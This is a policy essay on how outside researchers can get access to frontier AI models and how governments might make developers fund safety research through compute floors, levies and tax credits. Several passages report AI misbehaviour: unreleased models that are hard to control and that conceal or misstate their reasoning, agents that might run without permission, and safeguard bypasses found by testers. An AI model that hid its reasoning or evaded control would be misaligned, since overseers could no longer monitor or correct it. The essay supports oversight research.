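A delay of several months understates how far behind outsiders are, because it compares open models with closed ones that the public can use. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Other models may never be released. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

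In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, academics who now wait a few months to study a new model could wait indefinitely.

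Some of the danger also comes from companies using models internally before release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR concluded that in February and March 2026, AI agents at the four companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, though they could not have made such an operation hard to shut down. Outsiders who had to wait for the public versions could not have investigated this at the time.

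Researchers may also need deeper access to the newest models than to earlier ones. Mills's sources said some internal models concealed their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. If so, unedited reasoning of the kind METR obtained will become less useful as evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing was becoming very hard and would need new techniques, such as those based on interpretability. Outside researchers can develop those techniques on open models, but only the companies can try them on the models that worry their staff.

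### Why companies refuse

The risk of theft is the best reason to refuse anyone a copy of the weights, because a company could never be sure of getting them back. It is a weaker reason to withhold probabilities and internal activity, although an evaluator could use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Even black-box access carries some risk, because a model's answers can be used to train another model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using Claude's answers on an "industrial scale" to train cheaper models, while critics call this a standard part of AI development. A safety researcher with $1,000 of credits could not copy much that way.

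Misuse is mainly a concern when companies remove safeguards or allow fine-tuning. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even if evaluators are honest, someone else might steal their list of ways around the safeguards. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames.

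Access to training data and records puts trade secrets most at risk, and evaluators who work with several companies could carry ideas between them. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, think companies exaggerate the danger of publishing general technical information, because their main rivals probably know most of it already. OpenAI published this kind of information in 2020, when it described GPT-3's design and training method. Fist and colleagues make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched. Companies may also want to avoid bad publicity, which Charnock and colleagues list among the risks of giving evaluators more access.

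Any access beyond the public service requires staff to set up accounts, answer questions and review what the evaluators want to publish, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation.

Technical safeguards could deal with much of the rest. With the remote access that Casper and colleagues describe, the weights never leave the company's servers. Temporary accounts and logs of every action would discourage misuse. For the most sensitive material, evaluators could work in a secure room at the company. Secure enclaves, which let an outsider run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets, are still too inefficient for routine use on large models.

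Most of these objections also weaken as a model ages. xAI has published the weights of Grok-1, which is no longer a frontier model. Older closed models would be valuable to outside researchers because their developers have tested them extensively and millions of people have used them. Researchers could check whether their tools find the faults already on record before anyone relied on those tools for a new model.

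## How governments can obtain model access for researchers

Governments can buy chips, but they cannot buy the weights of Claude or GPT, so they have to persuade or compel the developers to let researchers study those models. So far, governments have mostly obtained access for their own staff and for auditors. A right to audit does little for academics, who choose their own questions, may need to compare several companies' models, and have to publish their results before anyone else can build on them. An auditor, by contrast, checks one company against a set standard and can do that well in a confidential report.

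### Agreements with government institutes

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release. UK AISI also tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. The institute vets its own staff, and the developer decides what those staff can see.

Companies agree partly because the institutes' tests are useful to them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes tests that use classified data to assess chemical and biological risks, and says the US nuclear security agency checks Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. By combining them, an attacker could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one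 business day. Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models without safeguards. The institutes' testers found a general way around the safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system as a result.

The security and trade-secret objections are weak for government staff, who can hold security clearances and whose employer does not sell a rival model. But UK AISI said in 2024 that it would publish only some of its results and withhold proprietary or security-sensitive details. A company can also end a voluntary agreement, which gives an institute a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

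Outside researchers benefit only if they work with the institute. An agreement between Google DeepMind and UK AISI in December 2025 is closer to research than to inspection. It covers joint studies, including how to monitor a model's written reasoning, and promises access to DeepMind's own models and data. A university team could in principle join such a study if UK AISI wanted the project.

### Access in exchange for money

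Kraprayoon's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have DARPA and NSF lead a consortium of government agencies, AI companies and universities. The companies would contribute model access and compute credits. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies have had deploying their models, and the companies would get early use of the results and a share of the intellectual property. The companies would keep full rights to use the results commercially, while the government could use them for any of its own purposes. As an alternative, Kraprayoon suggests a patent pool, which would let a company use all the patents in it under a single agreement.

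Suppose a university team in the consortium invents a way to detect when an AI agent hides its reasoning. The company that supplied the model could sell products that use the method, and the Defense Department could use it on its own systems. A rival developer could use it only if the consortium's terms allowed it. AI Forge, which also promises teams access to frontier models, prefers open-source licences, which would let every developer adopt the method.

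Now suppose the team finds that the company's own model often hides its reasoning. Commercial rights to that finding are worth little, and the company could lose customers if it is published. Kraprayoon specifies who may exploit the results but not who may block their publication. The funding agencies should settle this in the contract before the work starts. For example, they could give the company 30 days to identify trade secrets in a draft but no say over its conclusions.

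A company that trades access for money can address the security objection by choosing what to offer. It might provide a fine-tuning service and withhold everything else. This makes the deal easy for companies to accept, but a poor way to get access to unreleased models or training data, which companies guard most closely.

Governments can also bargain as customers. A health service could buy only from developers that let a set number of vetted teams fine-tune their models. A small contract would not be enough, since a company with Anthropic's computing bills could easily turn down a $10 million sale.

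### What inspectors can demand

The European Commission probably has the strongest access powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model through an API or deeper access, including to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. A professor could be appointed but would be answering the Commission's questions under its confidentiality rules. The Act exempts research and testing before models reach the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could inspect a model that a company keeps for internal use.

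The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, gives researchers more access. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. After release, they must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Each company chooses its evaluators but must publish its selection criteria, so a university team can apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

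Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The White House set this deadline under the companies' voluntary commitments, which provide access for auditors but not for researchers. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

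Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who would evaluate the models.

| Rule or bill | Who gets in | Who chooses them | What independent researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission staff and appointed experts | The Commission | Nothing unless appointed |
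| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators | The company, by published criteria | A chance to apply |
| White House commitments | Auditors | The company | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed verifiers | The company, from a licensed list for verifiers | Subcontracts from a verifier |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Not yet clear from public accounts | No right announced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators based in the company | The government | No right announced |

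The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has since changed, shows how much an inspector might see. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times as many as a 400-billion-parameter model needs for 15 trillion tokens. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. The office of Rep. Obernolte, the July bill's Republican sponsor, presented the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller firms.

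Auditors and verifiers would have access to whatever records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. The verifier would have to cover models the developer uses only internally, report at least every six months and describe any material limits on its access. The developer could pay for the work but could not make the payment depend on the result. The developer would have 30 days to publish a redacted copy of each report. If federal or state officials thought the developer had redacted too much of a verifier's report, the regulator could read the full version in private and rule on the redactions. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

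An academic pursuing their own research question would get none of this. A verifier could subcontract part of an assessment to a university laboratory, but the laboratory would have to follow the same confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules, so one that relies on free credits from OpenAI might not qualify. Researchers also could not obtain the full reports through freedom-of-information requests, because the bill exempts the reports.

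The July text's definition of deployment would help researchers, though. A company must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but giving the model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. The company could therefore let academics test an unreleased model without publishing a report first.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so they could add a clause for researchers.

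The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model (Targeted News Service). Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. A monitor working in the company every day might notice problems that a visiting academic would miss, but would need permission to share them with academics for study.

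Any of these systems could run short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy nonprofit, warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. It suggests that, with about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing. CAISI's current budget is $15 million according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), or up to $10 million according to Roll Call. A proposal from June would have authorised $100 million a year. If an agency doesn't have enough staff to inspect the companies, it probably won't spend much time vetting academics.

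### A right of access for vetted researchers

The main precedent for giving researchers a legal right of access comes from social media. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health, or what the platform does about them. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the result, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to supply the data.

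The platform has 15 days to object that access would seriously weaken its security or expose trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

An AI law could use the same procedure. Suppose a university laboratory asks for a closed model's weights to study how the model deceives people. The developer objects that someone could steal the weights, and offers to let the laboratory record the model's internal activity on the company's own servers. The regulator checks whether the study would still work and, if so, accepts the offer and the project goes ahead. Under a voluntary programme, the developer's objection would probably end the project.

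The Digital Services Act took full effect in February 2024, but researchers could not use the vetted route under Article 40 until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules came into force. This 20-month delay is longer than many AI models stay at the frontier.

Article 40 also gives researchers a simpler right to data that is already public, but platforms have resisted even that. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting public data so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public posts themselves.

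These cases suggest that a company can formally comply with an access law while supplying something of little use, though they do not show how well the vetted route works. An AI regulator would need technical staff who could recognise an inadequate substitute, such as a few output probabilities offered for a study that depends on fine-tuning.

Access to a model would also cost the company more than access to stored posts, because it has to keep the model running and answer the researchers' questions. A law could limit the number of projects. If five developers each admitted ten teams a year, there would be 50 projects, close to the Alignment Project's 60. The regulator could prioritize questions that nobody can answer with an open-weight model.

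A US state could try this before Congress does. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from requiring developers to hand over models or weights for outside assessments of catastrophic risk, though states could still have set conditions on the AI they bought. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

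Some researchers can use the same product as the public but need an assurance that the company won't punish them for testing it. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will help plan a cyberattack may break its terms of use. The company could close the account halfway through the study, or sue. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith, and CSET recommends one that covers account suspensions and legal action.

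A safe harbour could cover anyone, including independent researchers with no university to vouch for them. Nobody would have to approve researchers in advance, and the company could not veto what they publish. But they could study only what an ordinary customer can access, so a safe harbour would not help with interpretability research or the study of unreleased models.

The EU's code of practice already gives outside evaluators limited protection. Companies that sign it may not retaliate against the evaluators they admit, whether through legal action or technical means such as closing their accounts. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. This limit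 is much better for academics than the secrecy rules of Anthropic's bug bounty.

Researchers have weaker legal protection in the United States. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and a study of whether a model flatters its users may not count as security research at all. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed, but independent researchers would not. Members of the public could report serious incidents confidentially, but the regulator would be required to review reports only if they came from developers.

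The main security objection to a safe harbour is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Conditions like those in the EU code would partly address this, since anyone who carried out a real attack would lose protection. Researchers could also register an account and describe their project beforehand, so the company would know which alarming requests to expect. Trade secrets are a smaller concern because researchers see only what paying customers see. A cap on protected queries would stop anyone from using the safe harbour to collect enough answers to train a rival model.

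### Secure facilities

For research that needs a model's weights, a government could set up a site where researchers can work with the weights but cannot take them away. National statistics offices already do something similar with tax and health records. At the US Census Bureau's research data centres, for example, approved researchers analyse confidential records on secure computers. Staff check the results before releasing them, to make sure they could not be used to identify a person or business.

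The same arrangement would also protect well against model theft. If the facility let each researcher take out no more than 10 megabytes of checked results a day, one researcher would need 80,000 days, or about 219 years, to copy a 400-billion-parameter model that takes up 800 gigabytes. Ten megabytes is still plenty for charts, tables and a draft paper.

The facility would protect trade secrets less well, because a researcher could remember the outline of a new training method and write it down at home. The facility could keep training records out of most projects and require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements. It could also bar them from joining a rival developer for some months, though this would put off young academics who may want industry jobs.

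The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let developers impose strict conditions on their auditors, including limits on note-taking and a requirement to read material on the premises. An auditor can still reach a verdict under those conditions, but an academic who cannot take away notes, code or measurements has nothing that another team can check. Researchers therefore need someone other than the developer to decide what they may take away. Governments could adapt the bill's procedure for disputed redactions. The regulator would read the full paper and rule within 30 days on whether a passage reveals a secret, and could not cut a passage because the result is unflattering.

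The owner of the building where researchers study the model will affect how independent their research is. On a company's premises, its staff could watch the experiments and prepare a reply, or fix the specific fault the researchers were about to report. UK AISI or CAISI could run a neutral facility, but the developer would have to send its weights there, which gives thieves another target. CSET warns that even the companies could take years to protect weights from hostile states, so few of them would trust a new public facility with an unreleased model.

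Starting with older models would be more realistic. The chips are affordable, since renting the 80 H100s needed to fine-tune a model of that size would cost about $2.1 million a year. Guards, secure computers and staff to check the results would add to that. If the facility went a year or two without a leak, the government would have a much stronger case for asking developers to give researchers access to their newer models.

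## Making AI developers pay: compute floors, levies and tax credits

Governments can also leave safety research to AI developers and make them pay for it. The most direct way is a safety compute floor, which requires developers to use at least a given share of their compute for safety research. A levy would collect money from developers for someone else to spend, while a tax credit would refund part of what developers themselves spend on the research.

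### What companies have promised and spent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to its new Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The company disbanded the team less than a year later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20 percent. Executives repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

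The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also tied the promise to the compute it held in 2023. Suppose the company used 100 units that year and then tripled its use every year, roughly in line with the growth of its spending. Over four years it would use 4,000 units. If the team received 20 units in total, its share would be 0.5 percent, and even 20 units every year would be only 2 percent. A legal floor would have to apply to current compute and name the period over which officials measure it.

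In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) called on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. These budgets include salaries, so a company could meet the target while devoting a much smaller share of its chips to this work.

The best figure for what a company actually does comes from Anthropic, where safety work took up about 6 percent of AI research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research compute excludes the compute that serves customers. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73 percent went to research, safety work would take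 up a little over 4 percent of total compute.

The estimate covers one week and depends on staff labelling their own work as best they could. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needes less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure the company's effort on safety. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. No other developer's figure is available for comparison.

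### A floor enforced by publication

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed requiring American developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise to about 25 percent. A second rule would reserve perhaps 70 percent for outside customers, and together the two rules would leave little compute for making models more capable.

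The AI Futures Project would enforce a floor by having auditors check that a company has published the work it counts as safety research. It expects auditors to struggle to judge whether the work really is safety research, because most research mixes safety with other aims and the company knows far more than any auditor about what a project is for. Suppose a company finds a faster way to train models and counts the experiments as safety research. It would have to release the results and the code, so it would pay for all the experiments while its competitors got the method free. It would do better to run those experiments on its ordinary research compute.

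The floor would start low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all the required compute on capability research. With prior approval, companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies published any capability gains. Once the rule was producing safety progress without much capability progress, the government would raise the floor.

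The main drawback is that the research may become less relevant. A company that must publish its experiments has a reason to leave out its newest algorithms, so its researchers may study an older or simplified system. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have described unreleased models that are hard to control, and a company would be least willing to publish details of those. Some results are also dangerous to publish immediately, such as a working way around a competitor's safeguards. The AI Futures Project is unsure where to strike the balance. It considers another approach competitive with required publication. Under that approach, auditors would judge whether work is safety research, estimate what the company gains from any capability insights, and adjust the compute floor accordingly.

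A high floor could also require more computing than good safety experiments can use. Anthropic now spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Five percent of that is $2 billion, and the 25 percent floor would require $10 billion. Even $2 billion would give each of the field's 600 to 900 technical staff more than $2 million of computing a year if they all worked at Anthropic. It could instead run about 57,000 AI agents around the clock at Chen's $4 an hour, but people would still have to check what they found. A developer short of worthwhile projects will be tempted to count ordinary work as safety research.

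It is unclear whether the US government could impose any of this now. The AI Futures Project thinks it could already make companies slow down, with little preparation, but makes no detailed legal argument. It acknowledges that some of its proposals, and an agency with the power to compel audits, may need approval from Congress. A compute floor would probably need a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, and directing billions of dollars of private computing would probably count as one.

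Mandatory publication raises a separate problem because the government may owe companies compensation for disclosing their trade secrets. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, but Monsanto's claim was weaker for data it had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A floor that set out the publication rules in advance would therefore be safer than one that demanded the release of past work. A voluntary floor could avoid both problems, but the White House commitments of September 2026 set no compute share for safety research, as Gan points out.

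### Checking where the compute goes

Officials cannot enforce any required share of compute without knowing what a company's chips are doing. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that audited disclosures have to come before nearly every other limit on AI research, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

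*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how the disclosures could work. A company would log the chip-hours each job used, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly selected projects that it had not classed as capability research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. An outside auditor would check the records.

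Larsen and Dean would cap capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by a year, though they doubt it would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. In their illustration of a slowdown, capability research falls from 64 percent of compute to 19 percent. Companies sell most of the freed compute to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent, while research without significant capability effects rises only from 4 to 11 percent.

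A cap on capability research is easier to enforce than a floor on safety research because the regulator can treat doubtful cases as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) recommend this approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* because counting harmless work as capability research does less damage than missing work that speeds up progress. Under a floor, the same rule would disqualify real safety work that happened to make models more useful.

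Accuracy also matters more for a small floor. Larsen and Dean think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead them. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, the possible error is larger than a 5 percent floor.

### Who should give up the compute

To use more chips for safety research, a developer must take them from capability research or from serving customers. Gan modelled this choice for one developer during a dangerous 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. In the model, a developer moving at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

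Safety research in the model builds up knowledge, which reduces the danger at every later moment by the same proportion. How fast knowledge grows depends on *s*, the share of compute that goes to safety:

learning multiplier = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

The first half represents what a company learns without dedicated compute, for instance by studying models already in use. The second half grows with the square root of the share, so it has diminishing returns. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent multiplies the second half by about 1.41, which raises the total from 1 to 1.21, meaning the company learns about a fifth faster.

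| Safety share of compute | Learning multiplier | Months of learning needed to halve the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |

The last column uses Gan's baseline rate of learning and holds the model's capability fixed. By this formula, raising a floor from 5 to 25 percent would require five times as much compute and make learning 62 percent faster.

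Gan's regulator may take from customers up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Spreading this reduction evenly would raise safety research's share of compute to 14.8 percent and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating it early would cut the chance to 51 percent. Under this early plan, safety research would start with more than a third of all compute and fall back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the early plan would reduce it to 14 percent.

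Early spending does better partly because early knowledge protects for longer, and partly because it takes fewer chips away from customers. A developer that starts with 100,000 chips will have 800,000 after 18 months, so a tenth of its compute is 10,000 chips at the beginning and 80,000 at the end. In the model, both produce the same amount of learning, because only the share matters. That assumption is questionable, because 80,000 chips can run many more experiments. If the part of learning that needs compute instead grew with the square root of the total stock of chips, the saving in chips would no longer favor early spending, but early knowledge would still protect for longer.

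The AI Futures Project's floor rises over time, while Gan's ideal safety share falls. The two proposals differ mainly because the AI Futures Project wants to test the publication rules at a level where mistakes do little harm, whereas Gan assumes the rules already work. A government could follow both by piloting a low floor now, so that it is ready to impose a high one when AI begins to automate coding.

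In the model, each point of compute moved into safety cuts the danger by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. This is because slowing capability research delays more dangerous systems and gives safety knowledge longer to build up. But each point taken from capability research also delays the end of the 18 months by about three days, so customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need.

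Whether the delay is worth it depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the dangerous period ended, they should give up the compute for safety. Below that threshold, they lose less by waiting, and capability research should give up some compute too.

The answer changes when capability research already has most of the chips, because losing one percentage point of them then slows it very little. Gan finds that when research's share is above about 64 percent, capability research should give up the compute, no matter how much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that the company may have passed this point, although the 73 percent of compute that doesn't go to paying customers also includes free users and internal use.

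These thresholds depend heavily on how much customers value extra computing. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of the service they receive. If it rose with the fourth root, capability research should always contribute. If it rose with the three-quarters power, customers should pay even when they could later use no more than 45 percent of compute. Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute has more support. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model with an exponent of 0.45, close to Gan's 0.5. The conclusion about who should pay changes only if this exponent falls below 0.31 or exceeds 0.85.

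The risk figures are judgments. The 75 percent again comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40 percent. A floor helps little in this model if safety research progresses slowly. When Gan made safety research a quarter as productive and left the dangers unchanged, the chance of catastrophe was 97.9 percent at full speed and 96.8 percent with a steady safety share of 14.5 percent.

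Gan also assumes that a regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the split, and that the developer has no aims of its own. In practice, Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and does not assess it by individual workload. The model is useful for deciding who should give up compute and when, but it is not evidence that a real compute floor would cut the risk of catastrophe by 24 points.

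### A levy on chips or compute

Officials can collect a levy without deciding what counts as safety research. They could tax sales of advanced chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers, or the compute that large developers use. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's compute spending would raise about $400 million a year, 11 times the funding in the Alignment Project's first round. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, which a levy of about 0.2 percent on the same spending would cover.

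A levy this small would barely affect what developers do with their chips. A company whose compute spending quadruples every year will not cancel a training run because it costs 1 percent more. A much larger levy could make AI less safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled similar developers that divide their spending between safety and performance as they race. Making compute more expensive increased safety only if extra spending raised performance faster than it raised safety. Otherwise, it made the outcome more dangerous.

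A tax on chips would also fall on universities and hospitals unless the law exempted them, and developers could avoid a national tax by using data centres abroad. A tax on compute use could apply only to companies above a certain size. But if it covered compute used for capability research and exempted compute used to serve customers, officials would need the same kind of records as for a cap.

Collecting a levy also leaves the government with the harder job of spending the money well. American utilities paid a levy on nuclear electricity from 1983 to 2014 to fund permanent storage for their waste. The fund grew to tens of billions of dollars, but the country still has nowhere to store that waste permanently. A safety levy would need a body ready to award the money, and that body would face the same shortage of researchers as any other large funder. Its grants would at least go to people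 the developers had not chosen. Those researchers would still need access to the developers' models, which in-house researchers working under a compute floor already have.

### Tax credits and relabelling

A tax credit leaves the choice of research to the company. American developers can already claim a federal credit for research in general, including the cost of renting computers, so taxpayers help pay for capability research too. A safety credit would have to be more generous than the existing one to change how companies divide their effort. It would not help nonprofits, which pay no income tax, or loss-making start-ups unless the government paid it in cash.

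Tax credits for research generally increase research. In *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, Hall and Van Reenen (2000) reviewed the evidence and concluded that a dollar of credit leads to about a dollar of additional research. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) compared British firms just below and just above a size limit for more generous tax relief. The firms that qualified did substantially more research and filed more patents, probably because many of them were short of money. As with grants, the effect is likely to be weaker for companies with plenty of money, such as one that spends $40 billion a year on compute.

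Governments often try to avoid paying for existing research by rewarding only increases in spending. One common American formula gives a credit of 14 percent on spending above half the average of the previous three years. This works for a manufacturer with stable budgets, but not for an AI company whose spending grows quickly. If spending quadruples every year, about 95 percent of this year's total qualifies for the credit even when the company has not changed its plans. A safety credit would work better if it rewarded increases in the share of compute used for safety.

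Such a scheme would depend on companies counting their safety work honestly, and China provides good evidence of how companies respond. The government there taxed profits at a lower rate for firms whose research spending passed a set share of sales. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that many firms reported just enough research to qualify, while their other administrative costs fell. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24 percent of reported research spending. In Britain, the tax authority estimated that error and fraud made up about 17 percent of the cost of research tax relief in 2020–21, and nearly a quarter in the scheme for small firms.

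An AI company would have even more room to relabel. It could count making a chatbot follow instructions, filtering spam from training data or testing a coding agent before release as safety research. All of this work has some connection with safety, but the company would have done it anyway. If a company that really spent $1.6 billion on safety relabelled another $1.6 billion of other work, a 20 percent credit would cost the government $640 million instead of $320 million and produce no extra research.

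| Instrument | Who chooses the research | What officials must check | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor enforced by publication | The developer | How much compute the published work used | Research avoids the newest models |
| Floor enforced by auditors | The developer | Whether the work is safety research | Relabelling |
| Levy | The government or a body it sets up | Chips sold or compute used | Money goes unspent or funds work that would have happened anyway |
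| Tax credit | The developer | Whether the work is safety research, and how much the company did before | Relabelling, with taxpayers covering part of the bill |

The Chinese evidence slightly favours a floor over a credit. In the economists' simulations, a threshold was more cost-effective than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling was common. A floor is also a threshold, though companies may do exactly what it requires and no more. Relabelling to meet a floor also costs the taxpayer nothing, even if it defeats the purpose of the rule.

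### When safety work makes models more capable

Some work is both safety research and capability research, so even an honest company could not label it cleanly. The best-known example is training models on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. A safety compute floor would have counted that work and would also have helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

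Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often safety scores merely track capability. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether the models with the highest scores also did best on safety tests. On many safety tests they did, including TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company could improve its score on such a test just by training a bigger model. Other tests, such as some bias tests, had little connection with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

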